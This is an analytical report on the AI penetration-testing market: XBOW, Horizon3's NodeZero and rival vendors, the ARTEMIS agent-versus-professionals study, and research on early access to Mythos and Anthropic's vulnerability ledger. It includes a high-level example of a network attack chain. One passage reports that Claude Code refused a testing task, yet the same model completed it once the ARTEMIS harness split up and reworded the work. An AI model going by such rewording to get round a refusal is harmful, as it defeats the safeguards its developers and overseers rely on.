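Anthropic is also studying how to coordinate agents, which is one of the main things XBOW adds to a model. CyberScoop describes an experiment on 15 open-source projects in which agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities and a coordinated group found 266. The group used about four times as many tokens in total, or roughly a third as many per vulnerability. This result is good evidence that a harness still matters in 2026, but it also suggests that a lab can build a good one.

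### What XBOW can take elsewhere

XBOW's best protection is that it can change suppliers. It uses different models for different parts of a test and replaces them as new ones appear. De Moor told Sequoia that XBOW was happy to see the labs in "stiff competition", because its product improves whenever one of them pulls ahead. XBOW also avoids the cost of training a frontier model. It says on its website that vendors who fine-tune one model sell customers a "snapshot". That criticism could apply to Novee, although Novee's own model gives it more protection if the labs cut off access.

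Switching to a new model takes some work. XBOW found that Claude Opus 4.7 took smaller steps than its predecessor and used up its limited number of actions, so it changed the instructions to make the model attempt more at once (XBOW, 2026). The adjustments seem to have been small, but a customer who builds a testing system in-house would have to make similar ones for every new model.

The cheaper models strengthen XBOW's position further. If every American lab tightened its rules, XBOW could still run an open-weight Chinese model on its own computers and make up for some of the lost quality by making more attempts. It would lose some customers who won't accept a Chinese model, but its ability to switch should make it harder for any one lab to impose bad terms.

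De Moor also said that "most of the magic" lies in what XBOW builds on top of the models. XBOW has benchmarks, validators, a browser designed for AI agents, and records of thousands of attacks. XBOW (2025) reported that GPT-5 was much better at hacking inside XBOW's harness than in OpenAI's isolated tests. OpenAI had warned that better software around the model could improve its results.

XBOW's later tests weaken de Moor's claim. The miss rate fell from 40% to 10% when XBOW replaced one OpenAI model with another. Unless the harness also improved greatly in those eight months, most of the gain came from OpenAI, and XBOW's competitors can buy the same model. So the labs' progress improves XBOW's product but doesn't necessarily widen its lead over other vendors or free testing agents. XBOW invites buyers to compare its product with their last penetration test. They would learn more about what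 they are paying XBOW for by comparing it with a free agent running the same model.

Validation is probably the part of XBOW's product that customers would find hardest to replace. XBOW's *Drowning in Findings?* suggests using its validators on results from other tools, which would let XBOW earn money from the many possible flaws that the labs' scanners report. This business depends on models remaining bad at checking their own work. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged in 2025 that this might change, noting that Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with models that checked their own answers.

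## Horizon3.ai and the rivals that test whole networks

XBOW's agents try to break into a web application from outside. Horizon3.ai, now called Horizon3, sells NodeZero, which can also start inside a company's network and test how far an intruder who had already got in could go. NodeZero depends less on language models than XBOW does, so the labs have less power over it.

### From one password to the whole network

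Suppose the bicycle shop has grown into a chain with 500 computers, servers and other devices in its stores, offices and warehouse. Even if its website has no flaws, somebody who learns one employee's password can log in as that employee. The harm they can do depends largely on the identity system, which records who each user is and what each may open. Administrators change it whenever somebody joins, leaves or moves to another job, so mistakes and forgotten permissions accumulate.

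A test of this network might go as follows:

1. The tester guesses a warehouse worker's weak password and logs in to that worker's computer.
2. The computer holds the password of a maintenance account, and the IT department has used the same one on every machine.
3. With that password the tester opens another computer, where an administrator recently logged in and left usable login data behind.
4. As that administrator, the tester controls the identity system and can open the payroll, the customer database and almost everything else.

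None of this requires a zero-day or even a bug in the code, so a code scanner like Claude Security would have nothing to report. A conventional scanner might list the weak password and the shared account separately, as minor problems. The chain shows that they are serious together, and that giving each machine its own maintenance password is a simple way to stop the attack.

Ready-made attacks work better on networks than on websites. A company's website is largely custom code, but its computers and identity system are standard products that thousands of companies misconfigure in similar ways, so a vendor can write an attack step once and reuse it across customers.

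### What NodeZero leaves to a language model

NodeZero maps which of the machines and accounts it finds lead to others, then searches the map for a path to something valuable. Horizon3 says the attack steps are fixed and that its staff test them beforehand. NodeZero uses language models, including Claude, LLaMA and Mistral, for other tasks: reading files that might contain passwords, assessing which accounts matter most, and writing summaries for executives.

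Horizon3 says that NodeZero never uses generative AI to create or run exploits, though models can suggest a next step when NodeZero gets stuck. Models play a larger part in testing web applications, where each site is different. *AI Has Ideas. sqlmap Has Receipts* (Goyette, 2026) explains how NodeZero looks for places where a visitor's text could reach the database as a command. A model picks out the likely places, and sqlmap, a testing program nearly two decades old, checks them. If the model is wrong, NodeZero wastes a check or misses a flaw, but it shouldn't raise a false alarm. XBOW uses validators in much the same way.

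Fixed steps also make a test safer to run on live systems, because the vendor can try each step in advance and get a good idea of what it will do. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) warn in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* that a large scan can slow important services much as a deliberate flood of traffic would, and that some database attacks can destroy data. Horizon3 claims that nothing breaks when NodeZero attacks live systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Horizon3.ai raises $250M at $2B-plus valuation for autonomous pentesting* (2026). The company says it has safely run 310,000 such tests, but it doesn't explain what it counts as safe.

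Horizon3's *NodeZero Packaging* lists prices per asset. An asset is any server, workstation, network device, cloud resource or internet-facing service. An occasional test costs $15 per asset. Unlimited testing costs $50 per asset a year, or up to $85 with extras such as decoys that alert the customer to an intruder. The $50 subscription is cheaper than occasional tests for customers who test at least four times a year. A single test of a web application costs $10,000, compared with XBOW's entry price of $6,000.

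On 3 August 2026, Horizon3 (2026) announced a $250 million funding round at a valuation of more than $2 billion, about three times its $650 million valuation of June 2025. It said that annual recurring revenue had grown 120% in a year but gave no total, so outsiders can't calculate the valuation as a multiple of revenue. The company counted more than 7,000 customers, while SiliconANGLE reported more than 6,500, up from about 3,000 in June 2025. Both counts are more than double the earlier figure, which fits the claimed revenue growth. Two existing investors, NightDragon and NEA, led the round, so the new valuation didn't come from an outsider, although seven new investors accepted it.

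### Fixed engines against free agents

Horizon3's rival Pentera also uses a deterministic engine, which carries out each attack by set rules. Noam Hirsch, who markets Pentera's product, argued for this approach in The Hacker News (2026). If the bicycle chain changes its maintenance passwords and orders another test, an agent that chooses its own steps may no longer reach the customer database, either because the repair worked or because the agent tried something else. If the agent finds an open path in 80% of its runs, one retest in five would wrongly suggest that the path was closed. Pentera therefore fixes the sequence of the attack and lets a model adapt the details to the customer's systems.

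This objection is weak when the flaw is already known, because a vendor can save a successful attack and replay it after a repair, as XBOW does. Hirsch has a better point about measuring progress over a year, because a drop in findings means little if the agent searched differently each time.

An engine with a fixed library of attacks misses the same weaknesses every time. A clean result shows only that none of those attacks worked, and real attackers can now use models that improvise. A company that relies on Pentera or NodeZero might reasonably also pay for an occasional test by people or by an AI agent that isn't limited to a fixed library.

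### How the rivals differ

MindFort's *Pricing* compares MindFort, a small vendor of testing agents, with several competitors. It isn't fully reliable. It lists XBOW as having custom prices and no testing with source code, although XBOW has advertised an entry price and accepts source code from customers. But it shows that few firms publish a price.

| Product | Main targets | Proof offered | Safety on live systems | How it runs | Price |
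|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon3's NodeZero | Internal networks, cloud, identity systems | Completed attack path, replayed after repair | Fixed steps, tested beforehand | On demand or on a schedule | $15 per asset per test, or $50 to $85 a year |
| Pentera | Networks, cloud, applications | Attack that repeats exactly | Deterministic engine with guardrails | Often weekly or daily | Individual quotes |
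| MindFort | Mainly web applications | Working exploit | Guardrails | On a schedule, 6 to 12 hours per test | From $499 a month |
| Armadin | Networks, cloud, internet-facing systems | Complete attack chain | Guardrails, according to MindFort | Continuous campaigns | Individual quotes |
| RunSybil | Applications, cloud, infrastructure | Live exploitation | No public statement, according to MindFort | At each software release | Individual quotes |
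| Bugcrowd's Pathseeker | Internet-facing applications | Demonstration that others can reproduce | Guardrails and a manual kill switch | Continuous, with human testers on request | None announced at launch |

Hadrian, an Amsterdam company, tests the customer systems that can be reached from the internet. It raised $40 million in October 2026, bringing its total to $65 million, according to *Hadrian Raises $40 Million to Expand Autonomous Offensive Security Platform* (Townsend, 2026). An external test might find a server that the bicycle chain had forgotten to take offline, but it would find the shared maintenance password only if it first got inside the network.

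All the vendors in the table promise proof, so it has become a minimum requirement rather than a reason to choose one product over another. Buyers seem to pay mainly for access to the right target and for tests they can run often without worrying about damage. In a May 2025 review on AWS, one customer described using NodeZero alongside vulnerability scanners, then starting to replace them with it. The customer cited lower cost, fewer irrelevant findings, no need to install software on every machine, and safety on live systems, but not better hacking. This is only one customer, and NodeZero has since changed, but a fixed engine can meet all of these needs.

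The prices of application tests support the same reading. MindFort's $999 monthly plan covers four standard tests or one 12-hour test of the kind it recommends for compliance evidence. XBOW's tests start at six times MindFort's price, and Horizon3 charges ten times MindFort's price. If buyers thought these tests were interchangeable, the higher prices wouldn't last long. Some of the difference may reflect thoroughness, which buyers can't easily see, and some probably reflects trust.

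Armadin sells its software partly on trust in its founder, Kevin Mandia of Mandiant. *Armadin Raised $255.5 Million Series B at a Valuation Above $2.5 Billion* (2026) puts the firm's total funding at $445 million, seven months after it emerged from stealth. Its valuation is above the $2 billion mark that Horizon3 announced after six years of running tests. The higher figure reflects investors' hopes more than sales, and the article itself advises investors to check whether the product brings in lasting revenue. Armadin has one promising route to customers through a partnership with Palo Alto Networks. *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* describes an external assessment for Palo Alto's clients in which Armadin's agents do the attacking.

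Bugcrowd also earns money from the work of human researchers, so it has a different reason to sell an agent. SiliconANGLE's *Bugcrowd launches Savant Pathseeker for continuous agentic pentesting* (2026) reports that Pathseeker covers routine testing and lets customers pass difficult systems to people. Bugcrowd says automated tools tend to miss zero-days and flaws in business rules. That is doubtful as a general claim, given what the labs' models had found by July. Bugcrowd also has a commercial interest in making the claim, because it has a large community of bug hunters.

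### An agent beside ten professionals

Vendors rarely test their products against people on the same network. Lin and colleagues ran such a test with ARTEMIS, an agent they built, on a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and were asked to work for at least ten hours. The professionals and the agents started with the same kind of computer, and each professional had an account with a student's permissions. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted.

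The score added points for how serious each flaw was and how much skill it took to find and exploit. One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. Nine of its 11 findings were valid, compared with all 13 of the winner's. A customer may not care how much skill an attack took. If the score had counted only seriousness, that version of ARTEMIS would still have come second, and the winner would have dropped to fourth.

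Another version used only GPT-5 and came seventh, with six valid findings out of 11. According to the study, it cost $18 an hour, against about $60 for a professional on an average US salary. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the professional.

The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 scored 53.2 points in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a simpler research harness. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes. Claude Code refused the task, but the same Claude model did it in ARTEMIS, which divided up the work and worded it differently. On Cybench, a set of short hacking exercises, GPT-5 did not do clearly better in ARTEMIS than in CyAgent. ARTEMIS helped by keeping a long job organised, which is also much of what specialist vendors sell.

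ARTEMIS was worst at tasks that needed a graphical screen. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of Windows machines through a remote-access page. ARTEMIS found that page, reported minor problems with its settings and moved on. It also reported failed logins as successful, because the server answered each wrong password with a normal-looking page. When the researchers chose four flaws that ARTEMIS had missed and gave it hints, the GPT-5 version found all four. That suggests it could exploit these flaws but failed to identify where to look.

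ARTEMIS works without a screen, which helped it in one case. The professionals gave up on an old server when modern browsers would not open its web page, but ARTEMIS connected from the command line and broke in. It could also pursue as many as eight leads at once, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

Unlike in a real attack, the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, which made it easier. Ten people are also too few for firm conclusions about professionals in general. Newer models are much better at using graphical screens than the ones tested, so a repeat in late 2026 would probably favour the agent more. The study remains useful mainly because it took place on a live network with real users.

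### What a human test costs

The hourly comparison leaves out the cost of supervision. A member of the research team watched ARTEMIS at all times, ready to stop it, and someone from the IT department watched the network. If one supervisor costs $60 an hour, the better version of ARTEMIS costs $119 an hour, about twice as much as the tester it might replace. It becomes cheaper than the tester only if one person can supervise several agents or the customer trusts it to run alone. NodeZero's fixed steps are meant to give customers that trust.

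Customers also pay a testing firm's fee rather than a tester's wage. Fortune (2026) reports that a mock attack traditionally costs about $30,000 and takes two weeks, which is $375 an hour for 80 hours of work. Veiseh (2025), in *How Much Does a Penetration Test Cost in 2026?*, says most organisations pay $10,000 to $30,000 and cites an average of $18,300 from the testing firm Synack. Veiseh runs MindFort and benefits if human testing looks expensive, but these figures roughly agree with Fortune's.

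At that average and at Horizon3's list prices, the bicycle chain with 500 devices would pay the following each year:

| Tests per year | Human testers | NodeZero, paid per test | NodeZero, unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18,300 | $7,500 | $25,000 |
| 4 | $73,200 | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| 12 | $219,600 | $90,000 | $25,000 |

A company that tests once a year saves about $11,000 by using the subscription instead of a human tester, which may not be enough to justify giving up the tester's judgement. Faster support would add at least $7,500 a year to the price. With monthly tests, the subscription costs about a ninth as much as human testers. Few companies would have paid for 12 human tests a year, though, so for most of them the product adds testing they didn't have before.

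The result also depends on the network's size. At 2,000 devices, a single NodeZero test costs $30,000, as much as Fortune's human test. Human testers would probably examine only some of those devices in two weeks, so NodeZero gives the customer broader coverage, though people may do deeper work. Large customers may also negotiate a lower price. Vendr's *Horizon3* reports that the median buyer pays $18,600 a year, based on only three purchases.

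At $15 per device, testing a network the size of the university's, with 8,000 devices, would cost $120,000. The models for the better version of ARTEMIS cost $944 over its 16 hours. ARTEMIS didn't examine every machine, as NodeZero is supposed to, but even a hundred times as much work by the models would cost less than Horizon3's list price. Most of what a NodeZero customer pays is therefore for something other than computing.

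### How exposed these firms are to the labs

That gap leaves plenty of room for a cheaper competitor, and the labs have the necessary ability, as Mythos Preview showed on AISI's simulated company network. Lin and colleagues have released ARTEMIS as free software, so a customer with a capable security team can already build its own tester around a lab's model.

Horizon3 and Pentera have some protection from AI labs' decisions because their engines don't need a frontier model to attack. If Anthropic withdrew Claude, Horizon3's NodeZero would lose some of its ability to judge files and accounts, but Horizon3 could use LLaMA or Mistral instead. Anthropic's rule that users of a Mythos-based product can't direct the model matters little to a product that doesn't need a model to attack.

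Pentera says it also gets help from the labs, as a member of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's trusted access programmes. It says models have become a commodity, and sees its advantage in what it has learned about each customer's network from earlier tests. Outside attackers lack that knowledge, but customers have it and could give it to a lab's agent, so it gives Pentera less of an advantage over labs such as OpenAI than over criminals.

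Compliance rules are a stronger barrier, at least for a few years. NodeZero has FedRAMP High authorisation, which the US government requires of cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Horizon3 also says it helps customers comply with rules such as DORA, a European Union law that requires financial firms to test their systems. Auditors want a dated report, a known method and evidence that repairs worked, and a deterministic engine supplies these easily. A lab could earn the same approvals, but it would have to treat testing as a regulated service rather than another use of its model.

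Liability is another reason to buy a finished service, if the vendor accepts some. If the bicycle chain runs a lab's agent itself and the agent locks every warehouse worker out before a holiday weekend, the chain will have trouble blaming anyone else. A testing contract can make the vendor pay. But vendors commonly limit their liability, and advertising safe testing doesn't commit them to covering an outage, so buyers need to read the contract before assuming that the price includes this protection.

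Safe operation may be the first advantage to erode. GPT-6 Cyber seldom attacked forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests, and labs have good reason to keep improving on this. However, a model can still crash an old server that it was allowed to test. Horizon3's record of live tests should help it avoid such accidents, and a lab can't get that record from benchmarks on simulated networks.

Firms whose agents mainly attack applications are more exposed to competition from the labs. Pathseeker runs on frontier models, with added instructions from Bugcrowd's own testers, and OpenAI is moving towards the same kind of product. Goldman (2026), in *AI cybersecurity startup RunSybil, founded by OpenAI's first security hire*, reports that RunSybil's $40 million round included the Anthology Fund, which Anthropic, a potential competitor, runs with the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Anthropic would gain if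 RunSybil did well, but Anthropic's own testing business could become worth far more to it than a small stake in RunSybil.

Horizon3 plans to spend part of its new funding on agents that fix the problems NodeZero finds. The labs already do this well when the fix is a code patch. But many of the problems NodeZero finds are shared passwords or excessive permissions, and fixing these requires customers to trust an agent to change their identity systems more than it requires programming skill.

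## What early access to Mythos did to flaws, bug hunters and attacks

In April and May 2026, about 50 organisations had access through Project Glasswing to a much stronger tool for finding flaws than the public could buy. Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, treats the project as a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researcher's control splits firms into groups that can be compared. Across 177,104 vulnerabilities made public between January 2024 and October 2026, the study finds that firms with access disclosed many more flaws, and finds no sign that attackers used the extra ones. The evidence is much stronger for the first result than for the second.

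### The comparison with Chinese firms

Mosk follows 13 firms with access: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, from Huawei and Lenovo to small makers of home routers. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could use Mythos. Its terms also exclude Russian firms, but those firms publish so few flaws in the international catalogue that adding them to the comparison group does not change the results.

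The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a firm with access disclosed 20 flaws a month before the launch and 50 afterwards, while a firm without access went from 8 to 10. The second firm's disclosures rose by a quarter, and at that rate the first firm's would have reached 25. The estimated effect of access is therefore a doubling, from 25 to 50. This estimate is right only if both firms' disclosures would have grown at the same rate without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but a researcher can check whether they grew at the same rate before the launch.

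Over the six months after the launch, disclosures by the firms with access rose to about 2.2 times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms (an increase of 0.784 on a logarithmic scale). The average firm with access had disclosed 29 flaws a month, and the estimated increase is about 36 a month. Disclosures of the flaws that could do the most damage rose more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. The increase extended beyond crashes, which an AI system can easily confirm. Disclosures of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing permission check on the bicycle shop's invoices, rose about as much.

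The firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. A vendor usually reserves a catalogue number when it confirms a flaw and publishes the entry later. Publishing a backlog would have lengthened the wait between reservation and publication, but the median wait fell from 75 days to 22.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos

Anthropic chose large American firms with good security teams, which might have pulled ahead in disclosures anyway. Mosk finds that disclosures by firms with and without access did not diverge significantly in the months before access, and that a false launch date one year earlier produces no effect. Disclosures by the firms with access still about double when the analysis allows those firms their own growth trend, and leaving out any single firm makes little difference.

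These checks rule out a steady trend, but not some other change that affected large American firms in the same spring. OpenAI expanded its trusted access programme that April, and CRN lists Cisco, CrowdStrike and Nvidia among its supporters. Some of the effect attributed to Mythos may therefore have come from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's public models are another possible cause of the rise, since Chinese firms couldn't use those either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in February, the month Claude Opus 4.6 came out, the rise after Mythos shrinks from about 120% to 63%. This probably overcorrects, because some partners were already finding flaws with Mythos in March, and the calculation attributes those finds to Opus.

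A second comparison uses 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle, Adobe, Intel and several banks. It stops in May because Anthropic gave access to about 150 more unnamed organisations on 2 June, and some of the 26 may have been among them. The rise relative to these firms is about 40%, with a wide margin of error. The short window is part of the reason this figure is lower than the one for Chinese firms, since the rise relative to Chinese firms also started small and grew over the summer. Another possible reason is that some of the 26 already had Mythos. Anthropic gave it to more than 40 unnamed organisations at launch, and said in May that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. The 40% figure is still more useful for a buyer, because a large software company competes more with firms like Oracle than with makers of cheap routers.

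Mythos clearly helped the firms' own teams, but the study's data on who found the flaws also give reason to think it probably didn't cause the whole doubling. At the average firm with access, finds by the company's own staff rose from about 4 a month to 32, which Mosk considers the most direct evidence that the model worked. Reports from outsiders rose from 18 to 54, a larger increase in absolute terms. Some of those outsiders worked for other firms with access, but most were individuals with no known employer, who had only public models.

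### Disclosure rules and the speed of repair

Chinese law requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Mosk argues against the idea that officials tightened these rules after the launch, reducing Chinese disclosures and making the American firms look better by comparison. The rules date from 2021, and Chinese disclosures rose after the launch, from 157 to 193 a month. A clampdown should also have raised the share of flaws that researchers abroad published without the vendor's help, but that share fell from 63% to 61%. Mosk accepts that public data can't reveal flaws that officials kept out of every database.

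Firms also disclose only some of the flaws they find. Anthropic said its partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, while Mosk's estimate implies about 470 additional disclosures a month across the 13 firms. Mosk therefore treats the estimate as a minimum for the number of flaws the model found.

The same gap weakens the finding that repairs didn't slow down. Mosk measures repair time with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to vendors and records when each fix appears. The firms with access took no longer than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors, which pass fixes on to users, still took a median of one day. But these measures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed, so a backlog of unfixed flaws could grow for months without affecting them. Repairs were also slow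 before Mythos, when the firms typically took about 110 days to fix a flaw that the Zero Day Initiative reported and fixed only 28% within 90 days.

A vendor's fix protects only users who install it. Mosk has no data on installation and limits the conclusions to disclosure and repair by vendors.

### Where the bug hunters went

Anthropic didn't give Mythos to any of the outside researchers who earn bounties from these firms. Mosk follows 7,237 people and teams who were credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024 and didn't work for a firm with access. Those who had specialised in the code of firms with access now had to compete with those firms' own teams, which had a better model.

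After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the code of companies with early access to Mythos reported 57% fewer flaws there, relative to researchers who had worked elsewhere. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other companies outside China, and were just as likely to be active in any given month. Mosk concludes that these bug hunters moved to other code rather than quit, and that some of the benefit of Mythos spread to companies that never had it.

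The shift was smaller than the percentages suggest, because most hunters rarely get credit for any flaws. For the 981 who had done more than half of their 2024 work on the favoured firms' code, the effect was about one fewer flaw per hunter there every two years. Mosk also notes that their output in this code was already falling during 2025, so some of the decline may have had nothing to do with Mythos.

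The firms with early access still received plenty of outside reports. The number of flaws credited only to people with no credits in 2024 quadrupled, and the number with at least one finder credited in 2024 about doubled. The 57% figure describes how specialists did relative to others, in a market with far more reports. A specialist in Chrome or Windows competed with both a stronger in-house team and a crowd of newcomers, many of whom were probably using public AI models.

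### Whether attackers used the extra flaws

Publishing a flaw helps defenders repair it but also shows attackers where to look. Mosk uses two catalogues of real attacks, one from the US government and one from the security firm VulnCheck, to see how often attackers exploited the flaws each group disclosed.

| Outcome for the firms with access | Against Chinese firms | Against 26 large firms outside China, to May |
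|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already under attack when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases to estimate reliably | No clear change |

The first row is the source of the study's main result, a fall of about two thirds in the share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", and most of it comes from the rise in disclosures. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed roughly 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If the firms disclose 570 a month and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share falls to 1.1%.

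The number of exploited flaws is therefore the better measure of danger, and it didn't clearly change. But this result covers only the first two months after the launch, and the counts are too small to rule out a moderate rise or fall in attacks, though they do rule out a doubling. The comparison with Chinese products can't resolve this uncertainty, because the first evidence of attacks on them appears a median of 175 days after publication, while for the firms with access it usually appears on the same day.

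As models find more flaws, the share of zero-days would fall even if attackers carried on exactly as before. Firms often discover a zero-day because somebody notices the attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by scanning code has usually not been used in one, so every such find lowers the share. Mosk says the data don't show defenders getting to flaws before attackers, since the number of zero-days stayed at about four a month. Any such benefit should take longer to appear, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before Mythos existed.

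Still, there is no sign that more disclosure made things worse. A standard scoring system rated the new flaws as just as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones. Compared with the large firms outside China, public exploit code for the flaws grew by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks did not. Mosk attributes this to attackers having limited capacity and picking the most profitable targets. That limit may not last once attackers have models that do the work for them.

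### Anthropic's ledger and VulnCheck's review

Mosk's evidence on repair concerns large companies fixing their own products. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers. By June, Schneier (2026) was objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of these flaws and that Anthropic expected people to take its data on trust.

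Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard and a ledger of these reports. Each ledger entry starts as a hash, a fingerprint of the report that gives nothing away but lets anyone check later that the text hasn't changed. On 2 November the counts were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
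| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review (included above) | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

A week later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by Patrick Garrity, was much harsher. It counted 217 fixes for 37,966 findings, or about 0.6%. Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

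Both numbers are in Anthropic's records, but dividing one by the other is misleading. The larger number counts every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. The smaller one counts ledger entries marked "fixed", while the dashboard lists 629 patches, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*. This difference is probably mostly because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure window closes. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic has reported.

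Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings, yet Garrity also treats 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first. Better evidence for Garrity's point comes from an earlier VulnCheck review, which describes a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that the start-up AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it.

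The criticism of report quality is partly right. Anthropic says 94.2% of reviewed findings were real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decide not to fix. It doesn't cover the reports that Anthropic sends without review to projects that ask for them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Curl is unusually well checked, so reports to other projects may contain a higher share of real vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends unreviewed reports only for projects that already keep up with verified serious ones, which few volunteers can do. Severity ratings are another problem. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated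 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which gives it a reason to write a striking review, but Anthropic's own figures also show a serious backlog. The dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches on 22 May, according to Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list. The patched share has since doubled, from 6% to 12%. But each month, maintainers added only about 100 patches while Anthropic sent roughly 650 reports. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 flaws still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

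VulnCheck has also found 442 catalogued flaws that credit Anthropic, and only two of them have turned up in attacks. Garrity takes this to mean the danger was exaggerated. It fits Mosk's finding that AI mostly finds flaws that attackers weren't using. But the low number alone doesn't show whether the repairs prevented attacks or were never urgent.

### Whether repair now sets the value of discovery

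*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) offers an explanation for the backlog by dividing the cost of removing flaws into stages: generating possible flaws, checking them, proving their impact where necessary, preparing a fix, and getting the maintainer to review and release it. Models have made the first stage very cheap, but a longer list of suspected flaws adds little security unless people can keep up with the later stages.

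As an illustration, suppose a model produces 1,000 possible flaws for $50,000. Checking each one takes two hours at $100 an hour, or $200,000 in total, and 600 turn out to be real. For each real flaw, preparing a tested patch takes four hours and the maintainer's review takes three more, which adds $240,000 for patches and $180,000 for reviews. The whole job costs $670,000, or about $1,120 per accepted fix. A free model would reduce that only to about $1,030, whereas halving the time for the initial checks would reduce it to $950.

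The argument is persuasive for 2026, but it depends on how much of the later work people still do. Models already write patches and can test each other's findings. A maintainer's decision to accept a change is harder to delegate, because the maintainer has to deal with the result. Pesoli and colleagues also describe how Mozilla kept up. It fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, using a system that removed duplicates, tested patches and fed them into its normal releases.

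This helps reconcile Mosk's study with the ledger. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla pay engineers to repair their software and could move more people onto repairs when the number of findings rose. Many of the 680 projects that received Anthropic's reports depend on a few volunteers. The ledger excludes partners' fixes to their own products, and Mosk's measures of repair time exclude flaws that haven't been fixed yet. So large vendors probably did use Mythos to repair flaws, while Anthropic's reports to open-source projects arrived much faster than maintainers could handle. The 10,000 serious flaws from the first month suggest that even the large firms had a backlog, though the public record doesn't show how long it lasted.

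In November, Anthropic shortened the time that maintainers get before it publishes a flaw. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) replaces the usual 90 days with 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change takes effect in 2027 and was made because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026) in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are about to find the flaw anyway, but even the large firms in Mosk's study seldom met a 90-day one, and volunteer projects won't have any more reviewers to help them meet it.

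### What a head start is worth

Early access led software makers to repair more flaws, but so far there has been no measurable fall in attacks. A lab selling access can truthfully promise customers more findings, but the study gives it no basis for promising fewer breaches.

The benefit also went mainly to firms with a lot of code and engineers. Microsoft disclosed about 100 flaws a month before the launch and 592 from June to September, and Google went from 70 to 671. The Linux Foundation, the only open-source organisation in the group, went from 9 to just under 10. JPMorganChase had no entries, because the catalogue covers software that a firm publishes, not the systems a bank runs for itself. The study therefore misses some uses of the model. For example, Anthropic said in its May update that Mythos had helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

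The lead from early access doesn't last long. Oracle, which was not a named launch partner, went from 28 disclosures a month to 67 in April and May and 719 over the summer, more than Microsoft. Whenever Oracle got its tools, a few weeks' delay didn't leave it far behind. So exclusive access may be worth a high price for two or three months after each big jump in AI ability, but a vendor can't build a lasting business on it.

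### What bounties will pay for

The bounty market was growing before Mythos. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, a record and over 40% more than the year before. Google has since changed its rewards for Android and Chrome to favour the most valuable kinds of report. Mosk takes such changes as a sign that researchers now earn less for their time, but hasn't measured income. A hunter who moves from Google's code to a smaller company's may find more flaws but still earn less.

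Ordinary bug reports will probably lose value, because a company with a good model can find the same flaws itself and newcomers with public models will send it duplicates. Some projects are already discouraging minor reports. Since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because of an "avalanche" of submissions. Working attacks on hardened products sell in a different market. In 2024 the exploit buyer Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days. A list of suspected bugs can't command that price because it doesn't give the buyer exclusive and reliable access.

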